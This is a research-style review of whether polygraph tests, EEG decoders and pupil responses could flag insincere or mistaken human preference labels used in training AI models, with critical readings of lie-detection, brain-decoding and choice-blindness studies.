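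Two field studies avoided relying on confessions by using pairs of people, typically with contradictory accounts of the same event, so that one of them had to be lying. These studies found correlations of 0.72 and 0.80, in line with the other field results. The method is disputed. Ginton (2020) defended it in *A critical examination of Iacono and Ben‐Shakhar's critique of Ginton's innovative technique*, and Ben-Shakhar and Iacono (2021) replied in *Fallacies in the estimation of the validity of the Comparison Question Polygraph*. It does not carry over to preference labels, because two annotators who choose different answers can both be sincere.

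On the other side, Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019), in *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, reviewed the research published since 2003 and concluded that its quality had changed little. They think the Council's conclusions still hold, namely that the test does better than chance but has a weak scientific basis and an unknown error rate. The two sides disagree mainly about whether anyone can reliably estimate the test's accuracy in the field, so Honts and colleagues overstate the gap when they end by asking readers to choose between a test that is no better than chance in the real world and an imperfect but useful one.

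They also disagree about theory. Honts and colleagues argue that a test does not need a complete account of how it works, because doctors used aspirin for decades without one. The comparison is only partly fair, because researchers can run randomised trials of aspirin with real patients, while the Council found no field experiments on polygraph accuracy. That makes the missing theory a more serious gap for the polygraph.

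Several researchers in this debate have a stake in its outcome. The paper lists Mark Handler's employer as Converus, which sells deception tests. Handler and Honts conduct polygraph examinations and testify as expert witnesses, and Handler edits a polygraph journal. Honts and colleagues note that researchers who oppose the test also appear in court. These interests are a reason to check the analysis, and its most important problems are visible in the paper's own figures. About 93% of the variation between studies reflects real differences rather than sampling error, so the average of 0.69 is a poor guide to any particular use. Honts and colleagues also warn against concluding that all such tests are accurate.

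More recent work has not settled how accurate the tests are. The 2023 review *Lie Detection* concludes that physiological methods detect lies better than people who rely on watching behaviour, but still fall well below the legal standard of proof beyond reasonable doubt. Honts and colleagues similarly argue that the test is useful because unaided people are right only about 54% of the time. A developer would need a stronger baseline than unaided people, since language models and second annotators can already check a label.

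Even if Honts and colleagues are right on every point, their result covers only tests about specific issues. They excluded broad pre-employment screening from the analysis. They argue that results from mock crimes generalize to real ones, and in both cases an examiner directly accuses someone of a known act.

### Concealed information tests in the laboratory and the field

The concealed information test has stronger laboratory results and fewer critics. Ben-Shakhar summarises a meta-analysis that compared people who knew the hidden details with people who did not. Skin conductance separated the two groups by 1.73 standard deviations and heart rate by 0.88. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these figures correspond to AUCs of about 0.89 and 0.73. The P300, a brain response that peaks roughly 300 milliseconds after a rare or significant item, separated the groups most, by 2.55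 standard deviations, or an AUC of about 0.96. But one laboratory produced 80% of the P300 studies. Skin conductance worked better when tests used at least six questions and when participants had a reason to avoid detection.

Individual studies can show weaker results. Elaad and Zvi rewarded students if their strongest skin response was to the true item on no more than two of the six questions, and about a third earned the reward. An innocent person would exceed two by chance about 10% of the time, so this simple rule, using one sensor, catches about two-thirds of guilty people with a false-positive rate of about 10%. Some students also wrote about a happy or sad event before the test. Both moods tended to weaken the skin's response to the true items during the first half of the test but strengthen the cardiovascular response. Annotators who have just read something upsetting might show similar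 shifts.

The test seems to miss more guilty people in the field than in the laboratory. Ben-Shakhar describes two studies of Israeli police cases. In one, the test wrongly implicated 2% of innocent suspects and missed 42% of guilty ones. In the other, it wrongly implicated 5% and missed 20%. The examiners used about two questions per case, far fewer than researchers recommend, and gave the test straight after a comparison question test, when suspects' responses may already have weakened. A better procedure might have caught more guilty suspects.

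Japan's police run about 5,000 concealed information tests a year and no longer use comparison questions. Matsuda and colleagues report an analysis of 113 questions put to 38 suspects who knew the answers, as later investigation confirmed. Skin conductance detected that knowledge on 52.5% of the questions, heart rate on 49.5%, breathing on 38.1% and the pulse in the finger on 26.2%. These rates are for one sensor and one question at a time, and examiners do better by combining them. But the sample included no innocent suspects, so it can't be used to estimate how often an innocent person would fail the test.

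The main practical limit is finding suitable questions. Each needs a detail of the crime that the perpetrator noticed and remembered, and that innocent suspects have not heard from the news or an interrogator. In two experiments, innocent participants who had learned the details responded like guilty ones when tested immediately. After a delay, the two groups differed more because the innocent participants had forgotten more. By one estimate, 13% of the FBI's polygraph cases could have supported such a test. Honts and colleagues calculate that even in Japan, the police used it in only about 0.6% of the criminal cases they investigated in 2018.

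### A comparison question test for labels

Preference labelling is more like screening than investigating a theft, because the developer usually doesn't suspect any particular label. The annotator may also be unsure what an honest answer would be, for example when two responses seem equally good and the interface requires a choice.

In a comparison question test for annotators, the relevant question could be whether they really think the answer they chose is better, asked after each choice. A comparison question is harder to find. Asking whether the annotator has ever labelled carelessly might trouble honest people the first time, but probably not the hundredth. Honts and Gordon (1998) describe the same problem in polygraph testing, where examiners worried that probable-lie questions would lose their effect with repetition. This was one reason for developing directed-lie questions.

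To use directed lies with preference labels, a developer could tell annotators to choose the worse answer on a few pairs where the better one is already known, then compare their physiological responses on those pairs with their responses during ordinary work. The test would work only if honest annotators reacted more strongly to the directed lies than to ordinary pairs. There is little reason to expect this, because clicking on a bad answer as instructed is easy and has no consequences, while an ordinary pair may be difficult and may affect the annotator's pay. An honest annotator could therefore produce the pattern that examiners read as guilt. The developer would need to measure how often this happens in an experiment before using the method.

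A developer might also skip comparison questions and measure each response against the annotator's responses to easy, neutral pairs. This resembles an older polygraph format, the relevant-irrelevant test, which compares responses to accusing questions with responses to neutral ones, such as whether today is Friday. The National Research Council reports that polygraph researchers generally consider that format outdated. With labels, it could also lead the developer to mistake the effort of judging a hard pair for insincerity.

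A polygraph test is even less useful for detecting careless or mistaken labels, because the annotators who give them aren't lying. To catch carelessness, the developer could use the test while asking annotators whether they read both answers, but it would be simpler to ask them what the answers contained.

### A concealed information test for paid bias

A concealed information test can detect only specific knowledge, so it is poorly suited to checking an annotator's preference, which an examiner cannot place among four false alternatives like a hidden fact. Its most plausible use is to detect outside influence. Suppose a company secretly pays annotators to favour its model and tells them which phrase will identify the model's answers. An investigator who had obtained these instructions could show each annotator the real phrase among four similar ones and record the responses. Further questions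 could cover who made the offer, the sum and the method of payment.

The details would have to be chosen carefully, because an honest annotator who had read hundreds of the model's answers might recognise a phrase it often uses, just as an innocent suspect might recognise details of a crime from the newspaper. The payer's name or the sum offered would be safer to use. Even then, a positive result would show only that the annotator knew about the offer, which they might have refused. The developer would still have to examine that person's labels to find any insincere ones. The test would also miss an annotator who favoured one company for private reasons, without instructions from anyone, because they would have no secret detail to recognise.

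In a searching version of the test, investigators who do not know the details list several possibilities and look for one that produces unusually strong responses. Japanese police have used it to look for missing weapons. Ben-Shakhar describes a study in which researchers reanalysed earlier experiments as if they did not know the true items. They used patterns shared across participants to identify all of the true items in most cases, and to separate informed from uninformed people almost as well as the standard test does. The method needed at least two informed people in the group, and preferably five or more. A labelling firm that suspected one of five companies of paying its annotators could try something similar, as long as the real payer was on the list.

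At roughly half an hour per person, either version could be practical for investigating a suspected group of annotators, but not for checking every label. With Elaad and Zvi's timing, a single question takes 3 minutes and 40 seconds, so asking one question about each of 10,000 labels would take more than 600 hours.

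## Experiments that decode approval and perceived error from brain signals

Polygraph questioning is too slow for checking every label. Researchers who study reactions to AI systems have mostly recorded people's brain activity while they watch or read a system's output, then trained a program called a decoder to detect from the recording whether the person approved of the output or noticed an error. A decoder can produce a result within seconds of each event, so in principle it could check each label individually.

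### How researchers build and test a decoder

In *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning using EEG-based Implicit Human Feedback* (2020), Xu, Agarwal and colleagues had five people wear electrode caps and watch a program play simple computer games, such as navigating a maze. The researchers knew the correct move at each point, so they labelled a short stretch of EEG for each move as "error" or "correct". They filtered the recordings to reduce noise, converted each stretch into a set of numbers and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. The classifier is meant to detect error-related potentials, and for each new stretch it estimates the probability that the person has just seen an error.

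A decoder's apparent performance depends on the test data. The easiest test uses new trials from the same people doing the same task. The average AUC on this test was 0.89 for the maze and 0.77 for a game in which a cursor moves left or right towards a target. Testing on a new task is harder. On the maze, a decoder trained on a game about catching a falling egg reached 0.81, and one trained on the cursor game reached 0.69. For a company with hundreds of annotators, the most relevant test uses people whose recordings were not used in training. Brain signals differ so much between people that a decoder often needs a calibration session with each new user.

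### Turning perceived errors into rewards

Xu and colleagues used the decoded errors as an extra reward for the program playing the maze game, and it learned about twice as fast. In *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Kim, Shin and Lee (2025) tried the same idea on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a can and carry it past four obstacles. Their EEG came from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a robot make mistakes. For each person, they trained a decoder on the other 11. Accuracy was mostly between 70% and 90%, but barely better than chance for some people.

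At each step, the arm received an extra reward equal to 1 minus the EEG decoder's probability of an error. In the last third of training, the arm never succeeded when its only feedback was a reward for finishing the task and a penalty for collisions. With the EEG reward added, the success rate was 39%. A hand-designed reward for staying close to an ideal path gave 54%.

The 12 people never saw the simulated arm. Kim and colleagues replayed the old recordings while the arm trained, and they do not explain how they matched the recordings to its actions. If the simulation picked an "error" recording whenever the arm moved badly, it had already identified the bad moves and the EEG only added realistic noise. If the recordings played in a fixed order, they carried no information about the arm's moves. The study has no control run with shuffled recordings, which would have helped show how much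 of the improvement depended on the EEG.

The same group varied the weight of the EEG reward in a follow-up, *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals* (Kim, Shin and Jang, 2025). The success rate was 22% without EEG, 37% at a weight of 0.3 and 14% at a weight of 0.5. The researchers think the higher weight amplified the decoder's mistakes and made the arm too cautious, since the arm also had the fewest collisions at that weight. But in the first study, the highest weight tested, 0.7, worked best. The two studies used different reward formulas and training times, and results within each varied widely, so they give little guidance on how far to trust a decoder.

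### Why a weak decoder can train an agent but not judge a label

Suppose a decoder correctly classifies 70% of good moves and 70% of bad moves, and the agent earns 1 point whenever the decoder reports no error. A good move earns 0.7 points on average and a bad move earns 0.3. Any single reward may be misleading, but the agent makes similar moves thousands of times and learns from the average. If the decoder's mistakes are independent, a majority vote over 9 readings of the same move is right about 90% of the time, and a vote over 25 readings is right about 98% of the time.

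An annotator usually judges a pair once, so the developer has only one brain reading for each label. If 10% of labels are bad and the decoder works as well on labels as on moves, then in every 1,000 labels it will flag 70 of the 100 bad ones and 270 of the 900 good ones, so only about a fifth of the flagged labels will be bad. The developer could ask more annotators to judge the same pair and average their brain readings, but it could then also take a majority vote of their labels without using brain readings.

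A weak decoder might be more useful for checking annotators than for checking labels. With the same error rates, it would flag 34% of labels from someone who labels badly 10% of the time, and 50% from someone who does so half the time. A few hundred labels would be enough to tell the two apart. But this works only if the false-positive rate is similar for everyone, and decoders work much better on some people than on others. The decoder would keep flagging an honest annotator whose brain signals it misreads, however many labels the developer averaged.

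### How well decoders work on new people

Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025) show clearly in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback* how decoding differs between familiar and new people. They recorded fNIRS, which is less sensitive to movement than EEG, from 25 people and excluded two from the analysis. Participants watched or steered a robot arm, a lunar lander and the bird in the game Flappy Bird. In the watching conditions, the agent performed well until a random moment, then began choosing bad actions. The classifier had to distinguish good performance from bad using windows of brain data, most of them five to seven seconds long.

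The main measure was F1, the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value, which is high only when both are high. When the training and test data came from the same group of people, the two-class F1 averaged 0.67, compared with 0.50 for guessing. For people left out of the training, it ranged from 0.44 to 0.54 across the six conditions, which is no better than guessing overall. Calibrating the classifier with a fifth of the new person's data raised the range to 0.52–0.57. F1 for distinguishing three levels of performance averaged 0.46 for people included in the training, compared with 0.33 for guessing.

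Even the results for familiar people may be too optimistic. A new window started every second or two, so neighbouring windows shared most of their data. The study does not rule out that some neighbouring windows were split between the training and test sets, in which case the classifier had already seen part of the data it was tested on.

The labels were also based on how well the agent played, regardless of what the watcher thought. Some participants called watching the lander and the bird "boring", and if anyone stopped paying attention, their brain data would still have been labelled "bad performance" when the agent failed. A crash also looks different from a landing, so a classifier could succeed by detecting a response to the sight of a crash rather than disapproval. For preference labels, the developer needs to know what the annotator thought of an answer, and wrong answers may look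 much like right ones.

### Preferences inferred from readers of film reviews

Harada and Oseki (2025), in *Cognitive Feedback*, studied text, which is closer to what annotators judge. They used an existing dataset of EEG and eye movements from 12 people who read roughly 400 sentences from film reviews, each already labeled positive, neutral or negative. They paired positive sentences with neutral or negative ones, treated the positive sentence as the preferred one, and trained a language model to pick it.

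With the text alone, the model chose correctly 79.3% of the time. Adding EEG features for each word raised this to 82.9%, while adding random noise of the same size lowered it to 75.4%. A second version of the language model scored 79.1% with text alone, 81.6% with EEG and 77.4% with noise. For validating labels, the relevant gain is the first version's 3.6 points over text alone, because the larger gap between EEG and noise partly reflects the harm done by the noise.

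The noise control shows that the EEG features were more useful than random numbers, but not why. Harada and Oseki computed the features over the time each reader's eyes rested on a word, so the features might also carry information about reading patterns. Giving the model real EEG from a different sentence would have been a stricter control, because it would keep the general properties of brain data but break the link with the text. They also report no result for EEG alone.

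The readers saw one sentence at a time and tried to work out its sentiment. They never compared two sentences or said which they preferred. Someone may recognise that a review is positive and still find it badly written, so the 82.9% measures how well the model recovers sentiment labels, not the readers' preferences.

Harada and Oseki then used the decoded preferences to train a small language model, GPT-2-large, to write more positive reviews. It did about as well as models trained on human ratings or on the text-only model's choices. Since the text-only choices worked too, this result does not show that the EEG was needed. It does fit the averaging argument, because the model learned to write positively even though some of its training preferences were wrong.

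### Satisfaction with AI-generated images

In *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked ten people for their own judgements of AI-generated images. In each of 130 trials, participants read a prompt for five seconds, saw it with an image for three, and rated the image satisfactory or unsatisfactory. The best decoder predicted these ratings with 80.7% accuracy (chance was 50%) and an AUC of 0.88. A simpler method, a support vector machine, reached 77.9% accuracy.

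The researchers ran two controls to test whether the decoder was detecting preparation to press a button. They used EEG from 2.3 to 0.3 seconds before the press, and found that accuracy was highest between two seconds and one second before it. They also removed groups of electrodes. Accuracy fell most, to 75.9%, when they removed the electrodes at the front of the head, and least when they removed the ones over the areas that control movement. These results make hand movements an unlikely explanation. Eye movements are harder to rule out, because frontal electrodes also pick them up and the published processing steps include no correction for them.

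Satisfactory images may also have looked different from unsatisfactory ones. If a prompt asks for seven ice cubes and the image shows five, an EEG decoder might detect the mismatch, but so might a model given only the prompt and the image. Zhang and colleagues do not report how well such a model would predict the ratings, so the study cannot show what the EEG adds.

The most serious limitation for label checking is that the researchers dropped every trial in which a participant's two ratings of the same image differed. They expected ambiguous judgements to produce weaker brain signals, so the exclusion makes sense for training a decoder. But a person who changes their rating within seconds may have slipped or had no settled opinion, and a filter would need to catch those labels. The 80.7% figure therefore applies only to trials in which the two ratings matched.

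Zhang and colleagues also used the decoder to improve images. When it predicted dissatisfaction, another AI model examined the image and rewrote the prompt, for up to five rounds. For GPT-4o's image generator, the share of images that people found satisfactory rose from 65% to 92%. But they compared the final images only with the first attempts, not with images from a loop that rewrote prompts at random or always used all five rounds. The rewriting model could detect flaws from the image alone, so much of the improvement might have happened without the brain signal.

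### The circularity problem

Zhang and colleagues trained their decoder to predict people's ratings, which suits their intended users, who may be unable to speak or press a button. But this approach is a problem for a developer who wants to check the ratings, because a decoder trained to reproduce labels can learn to reproduce bad ones too.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a decoder predicts the annotators' labels with 80% accuracy, both when the labels are right and when they are wrong. If the developer flags every label the decoder disagrees with, 20 wrong labels and 180 right ones are flagged. Only 10% of the flagged labels are wrong, the same as among all the labels, so despite the decoder's 80% accuracy, flagging finds wrong labels no better than picking labels at random.

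Suppose a different decoder identifies the better answer 80% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the annotators' mistakes. It disagrees with 80 of the wrong labels and 180 of the right ones, so about 31% of the labels it flags are wrong. But it matches the annotators' labels only 74% of the time, so a developer who chose between the two decoders by how well they predicted labels would pick the other one, even though it is useless.

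A decoder trained on an annotator's labels may still detect some of the wrong ones. If the annotator's wrong button presses are rare and scattered through the training data, the decoder will mostly learn the brain activity that goes with intended choices, so its output could differ from the label when the annotator slips. It might also differ from an honest annotator's rare insincere label, if the person's brain activity still showed which answer they preferred. But if an annotator always votes for one company's model, the decoder may learn the brain activity that accompanies those votes as the normal sign of preference. And when annotators sincerely prefer a confident wrong answer, their brain activity and their clicks will probably agree.

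Adding text to the decoder, as Harada and Oseki did, can create another shared error. If annotators and the language model are both biased towards long answers, the model will tend to confirm labels that reward length.

### Decoders trained on whether a decision was correct

One way to avoid the problem is to train on cases where the truth is known independently. *Group Augmentation in Realistic Visual-Search Decisions via a Hybrid Brain-Computer Interface* (Valeriani, Cinel and Poli, 2017) did this for a visual task. Participants saw an Arctic scene full of penguins for a quarter of a second and said whether it also contained a polar bear. The researchers trained a decoder for each person to predict from EEG and response time whether that person's answer was correct. They combined people's answers into group decisions, giving more weight to answers the decoders rated more likely to be correct.

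In the first experiment, with ten people, this weighting beat a simple majority vote in groups of two, three, four, six and eight, and did about as well in groups of five, seven and nine. Even-sized groups benefit more because their majority votes can tie, and the researchers broke ties at random, whereas weighted votes almost never tie. In another experiment, participants saw a partner's answer and stated confidence before answering again. This raised individual error rates by almost half, and participants' stated confidence no longer tracked whether they were right. A brain signal could be most useful in situations like this, where stated confidence is unreliable.

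*Anytime collaborative brain–computer interfaces for enhancing perceptual group decision-making* (Bhattacharyya, Valeriani and colleagues, 2021) tested more directly what EEG adds. Ten people watched dimly lit video scenes and reported whether a figure was wearing a helmet or a cap. In the first of two experiments, adding EEG to weights based on response time and stated confidence improved group decisions for groups of two to eight. In the second, EEG helped at most of these sizes. The researchers formed every possible group from the same ten people, so the groups overlapped heavily and the statistical tests probably make the advantage look more certain than it is.

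A developer could copy this design by mixing in pairs where the better answer is known, training a decoder to predict whether each annotator chose correctly, and applying it to the other pairs. But Valeriani and colleagues assumed that people are usually less confident when they are wrong, so the decoder would probably miss confident mistakes like the vitamin D error. It might also work less well on long answers than on brief images, because annotators form their judgement over a minute or more of reading. On questions of taste, there may be no correct choices to train on.

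### Whether anyone has tested this on preference labels

A limited search of preprints and biomedical papers found no study that used physiological signals to flag individual preference labels and then checked the flags against an independent record of which labels were bad. Such a study may exist, but the closest published work leaves out at least one part of this test.

Xu and colleagues compared both human labels and EEG with known correct moves. They asked online workers to press one key when the program in the maze made a correct move and another when it made a wrong one. The program moved every 1.5 seconds. Workers who responded to at least half the moves correctly marked 74% of the right moves and 53% of the wrong ones. In a separate analysis of 12 people's EEG, the decoder correctly classified 70% of right moves and 73% of wrong ones. The decoder caught more of the errors, but the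 workers were under time pressure, and most said they would need between 1.5 and 3 seconds or longer per move. Because the key presses and the EEG came from different people, the study could not test whether someone's brain activity shows which of their own key presses were wrong.

Other projects use physiological signals to replace labels or to judge a model's output. *An EEG-based Image Annotation System* (2017) identifies pictures that contain a chosen type of object from viewers' brain responses, at ten images a second and with a best F1 of 0.88. Viewers give no separate labels that the EEG could be used to check. A patent application by Wang, Djuric and colleagues, *Physiological feedback for predictive models*, proposes using gaze to identify which of a model's predictions a person is looking at, and EEG or pupil size to detect whether they think it is wrong. This method would flag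 errors made by the model rather than by the person. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) studies preference labels, but it tracks reading through mouse movements and relates them to agreement between annotators, who can agree on a wrong label.

Zhang and colleagues may already have the data for a first step. If they kept the EEG from the trials they dropped, they could run the decoder on those trials and test whether its predictions were less certain when people later changed their rating. This would test only for unstable judgements of images, but each person's second rating would be a check that the decoder had not been trained on.

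## Whether the body registers errors that the person does not report

A bodily signal can filter out wrong labels only if it disagrees with them, so the annotator's body must respond to errors that the click does not show. Whether it does may depend on what the annotator knows. Annotators never notice some of their errors, notice others but don't report them, and notice some slips a moment after clicking.

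### Errors that the reader misses

Some labels are wrong because the annotator missed a false statement. In *How do Humans Process AI-generated Hallucination Contents*, Zhu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied such failures by recording EEG from 27 people, mostly students, as they checked an AI model's descriptions of photographs. Participants looked at a photograph for six seconds. After it disappeared, they read a one-sentence description, shown one word at a time for 0.75 seconds per word. They then pressed a key to say whether the description matched the photograph.

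The researchers picked 60 photographs for which the model had written both an accurate sentence and one containing a hallucination, a fluent but false statement such as a wrong object or a wrong count. Participants had just seen the photograph that contradicted each false sentence, so they could catch the error more easily than the annotator in the vitamin D example, who lacks the medical knowledge. Participants judged about 84% of the 120 sentences correctly.

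When participants recognised a hallucination, their brain response to the false word was larger than their response to accurate words in all four time windows analysed, from 50 to 750 milliseconds after the word. When they missed the hallucination, their response did not differ significantly from the response to accurate words in any window or brain region. Decoders gave a similar result. The best one separated recognised false words from accurate words with an AUC of 0.94 for people in its training data and 0.86 for a new person. For missed hallucinations, no decoder got above an AUC of 0.57, whether it judged single words or whole sentences.

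These results suggest that EEG reveals an error only when the reader has already noticed it, but the evidence about missed errors is thin. Participants recognised 86% to 91% of hallucinations, depending on the type, so a typical person missed only about seven of the 60. Averaging seven noisy recordings could easily hide a small response. The decoders' results also seem inconsistent. If the brain treats a missed hallucination like an accurate word, a decoder should distinguish missed hallucinations from recognised ones, yet the AUC for that comparison was also close to 0.5. The most likely reason is that the decoders had too few missed cases to learn from, in which case their failure is only weak evidence that no signal exists. A better test would train a decoder on recognised hallucinations and then run it on the missed ones.

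Between 280 and 550 milliseconds after a word, EEG usually reflects how hard the word is to fit into its context. Zhu and colleagues found no significant difference in that window between recognised and missed hallucinations, and suggest that people may have registered the conflict without becoming aware of it. But missed hallucinations did not differ significantly from accurate words either, so the data fit a weak response to them, or none.

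The accuracy figures also imply that participants wrongly rejected about a fifth of the accurate sentences. The analysis excluded those trials, although they are directly relevant to checking labels. If an accurate word that someone mistakes for an error produces the same EEG response as a real error, the response reflects the person's judgment, right or wrong, just as the label does.

### Choices that people do not recognise as wrong

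Researchers can also look for hidden awareness by changing a person's answer and seeing whether they object. In the original experiment of this kind, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected. According to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, 87% of the swaps went undetected at the time, and 70% were still undetected after the experiment. Psychologists call this failure to notice "choice blindness". Participants often explained why they preferred a face they had not chosen.

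How often people object to alterations depends on the material. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 118 people corrected 58.4% of altered answers about their own political attitudes. People may also grow suspicious as alterations are repeated. *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* reports that participants noticed 35% of first alterations but 47% of third ones.

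Wu's experiment applied this method to preference labels by swapping AI answers. Each of the 50 annotators judged 20 pairs of answers, and four of those judgments were followed by a swap. The page with the swapped answer did not show the other answer or say whether the one shown had been A or B. Annotators objected to 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 annotators never objected.

The 91% miss rate probably overstates how many swaps went unnoticed. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the annotator wrote that the answer was not the one they had chosen, so a complaint about its quality did not count. In 69 cases (34.5%), the annotator did not object but gave reasons that matched the answer they had originally picked. Only 42 justifications (21%) clearly drew on the swapped answer, and another 71 were too vague to classify. Nine annotators who had never objected later described the manipulation in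 a questionnaire. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* similarly found that 62% of the responses from people who missed a swap still followed their initial preference.

Wu takes the justifications that match the original choice as a sign of implicit memory. A more mundane explanation is that some annotators wrote their reasons from memory and barely looked at the page. Someone who has not read the swapped answer has nothing to react to, so sensors would not detect the swap.

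Wu argues that current training methods are unaffected by whether an annotator who did not report the swap had noticed it, because labelling platforms do not record physiological signals. But it matters for a physiological filter, because an annotator who noticed and said nothing might still have shown physical signs of surprise.

### Pupil responses to swapped choices

*Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments at the University of Tübingen that looked for that surprise. In the first, 41 people chose between colour photographs, and in the second, 23 chose between black-and-white photographs of faces. Each person made 30 choices. After eight of them, the screen showed the rejected picture for five seconds as if it had been chosen, while an eye tracker measured the pupil. The participant then explained the choice aloud. At the end, the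 researchers revealed the swaps and asked participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet showing all 30.

In the first experiment, participants reported 56% of the swaps at the time. They later identified 115 of the 138 they had not reported, and they seldom picked an unswapped pair. Of the ten people who had reported no swaps, nine said they thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key. In the second experiment, participants reported 60% of the swaps but later identified only 20 of the 68 unreported ones. Faces are harder to remember, and participants failed to identify nearly half of even the swaps they had reported aloud.

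Pupils widened more on swapped trials than on ordinary ones in both experiments, even when the participant reported nothing. Grassi and colleagues call this conclusive evidence that people notice swaps without reporting them. The behavioural evidence from the first experiment is strong. The pupil data add weaker evidence because they are averages over many trials and people, and an average can shift clearly while individual responses overlap.

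For a filter, the most interesting swaps are those that people neither reported nor identified later. In the first experiment, only 16 trials with such swaps, from 11 people, had usable pupil recordings. The average response was less than half as large as for reported swaps and not statistically distinguishable from the response on ordinary trials. In the second experiment, the response to such swaps was significant and about as large as for reported ones. But participants forgot so many of the faces that failing to identify a swap later is poor evidence of having missed it at the time. The experiments therefore leave open whether pupils respond to swaps that a person has not noticed.

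Grassi and colleagues also tested single trials. They set a threshold halfway between other participants' average responses to swapped and ordinary trials, then classified each of the remaining participant's trials by whether the response exceeded it. They classified 65.5% of trials correctly in the first experiment and 60.8% in the second, compared with about 50% for guessing. Pupil size did not predict whether a participant would report a swap, with 51.4% and 45.9% correct. This is consistent with people reacting the same way whether or not they report the swap, but measurements this noisy might miss a real difference.

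Another weakness of the comparison is that swapped trials always showed a picture the person had rejected, while ordinary trials always showed one they had chosen. Some of the widening could therefore be a response to a less familiar or less attractive picture. The researchers matched the pictures for brightness and contrast, but they acknowledge that other features, such as how memorable a picture is, could have affected detection. A control condition in which people saw their rejected picture, correctly described as rejected, would help separate surprise from dislike.

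An earlier experiment found a difference in pupil size between reported and unreported swaps that the Tübingen study did not. *Observing and influencing preferences in real time* (Pärnamets, 2015) describes 76 people who chose between faces and received false feedback on eight of 36 trials. They detected 59% of these swaps, and their pupils were wider on detected swaps than on missed ones. Pärnamets concluded that the missed trials had much in common with ordinary ones, which supports real blindness. According to Grassi and colleagues, a 2023 paper by Pärnamets and others found wider pupils on unreported swaps than on ordinary trials and attributed the widening to mental effort. Grassi and colleagues reply that those unreported swaps were probably a mixture, some truly missed and some noticed but not mentioned. The earlier data cannot show whether they are right, because there was no memory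 test at the end. The Tübingen experiments had fewer participants and may have been too small to find the difference between reported and unreported swaps.

### Slips noticed just after the response

An annotator who means to click A but clicks B may realise it within a second. Psychologists have studied such slips for decades, using simple, fast tasks in which people know the right response but sometimes give the wrong one. After these errors, averaged EEG recordings show a dip in voltage at the front of the scalp, called the error-related negativity, which peaks within about a tenth of a second of the response. Another change, the error positivity, follows a few tenths of a second later. Both signals come from people's own mistakes, whereas the error-related potentials that researchers have used to train robots and game-playing programs came from people watching a machine make mistakes.

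*Pupil dilation as a physiological marker of metacognitive processes* (Lenzoni, Horngacher and colleagues, 2026) summarises the usual interpretation that the first signal reflects unconscious processing of the error and the second reflects awareness of it. If so, the error-related negativity is the best candidate for detecting slips that the annotator never notices. But this signal depends on the brain having already worked out the right response, as it has when someone accidentally presses the wrong one of two keys. This gives no reason to expect a signal when an annotator reads two long answers and sincerely reaches the wrong conclusion.

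Lenzoni and colleagues showed 60 young adults the names of colours in coloured ink. Participants pressed a button when a word matched its ink colour, and held back when it did not match or when the same word had just appeared. After each of 368 trials, they reported whether they had made an error. Their pupils were wider after noticed errors than after unnoticed ones, which agrees with earlier research. Pupil size is therefore a better guide to noticed errors than to unnoticed ones, and participants also reported the noticed errors when asked.

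Slips are easier to look for in physiological signals than other labelling errors because the computer records exactly when the click happened. An analyst can check the second or so that follows for a response, instead of searching a minute of reading for a moment of doubt. But many annotators who notice a slip will correct it if the interface lets them. The signal would therefore add information mainly where the interface doesn't allow corrections, or where annotators avoid making them because doing so takes time or reduces their pay.

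### Signals of confidence

Donoso's proposal to weight each label by a neural signal of confidence relies on a related body of research, in which findings conflict even on whether pupils are wider or narrower when people are more confident. Lenzoni and colleagues also asked their participants to rotate shapes mentally, compare the sizes of shapes and recognise shapes they had seen before, rating their confidence after each decision. The researchers expected wider pupils before less confident decisions, as an earlier experiment had found. Instead, pupils were widest when confidence was highest in all three tasks.

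Timing may explain part of the conflict, but not all of it. The earlier experiment measured the pupil before the response, and Lenzoni and colleagues measured it after the confidence scale appeared, at least two seconds after the decision. But PsyPost's *Your eyes reveal how strongly you believe fake news* describes a study in which pupils widened more while people looked at headlines they later judged with high confidence. A developer who weighted labels by pupil size and got the direction of its link to confidence wrong would give the most weight to the least confident labels.

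Pupil size would also have to improve on annotators' own confidence ratings. In all three of Lenzoni and colleagues' tasks, people's accuracy rose steadily with their reported confidence.

de Gee, Correa and colleagues (2021), in *Pupil Dilation and the Slow Wave ERP Reflect Surprise about Choice Outcome*, examined what happens when people learn the result of a decision. Thirty-two students judged which way a faint pattern tilted, said whether they were sure, and then saw the word "correct" or "error". The researchers made the task hard enough that people were right about 71% of the time. Pupil size and a slow EEG wave both reflected surprise, meaning a mismatch between how confident people had been and how they had actually done. The two measures were unrelated to each other, so a filter might learn more from both than from either alone.

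On half the trials, strings of scrambled letters before and after the feedback made it hard to see. The surprise signals depended on people being aware of the feedback, so any labelling tool that shows annotators something and waits for a reaction will get no surprise signal from an annotator who does not read the screen.

### Showing annotators their choice again

These findings suggest a test that a developer could build into labelling. After each click, the screen would show the answer the system had recorded as the annotator's choice, and an eye tracker would measure the annotator's pupil for the next few seconds. The display should surprise an annotator who had meant to choose the other answer, so the system would flag the label for review if the pupil response was large.

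The developer could calibrate this test without relying on the annotators' labels. The system would deliberately show the rejected answer on a few pairs, as Wu and the Tübingen researchers did. A decoder trained on these known mismatches would not learn to reproduce bad labels. Calibration would still be harder with text than with pictures. Recognising a long answer takes time, so the surprise would arrive at a different moment on each trial, and a page with more text may also be darker. Repetition would weaken the response too, since pupils in the first Tübingen experiment reacted less to later swaps.

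The test would work best for clicks on the wrong button. It might also catch a lapse, such as denying that Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth is, if seeing the choice again made the annotator realise the mistake. It would miss insincere labels and sincere mistakes, because annotators who deliberately chose the worse answer, or who believed it was better, would see the choice they expected. Annotators who clicked carelessly or had no settled preference may not remember which answer they picked, so seeing it again may not surprise them.

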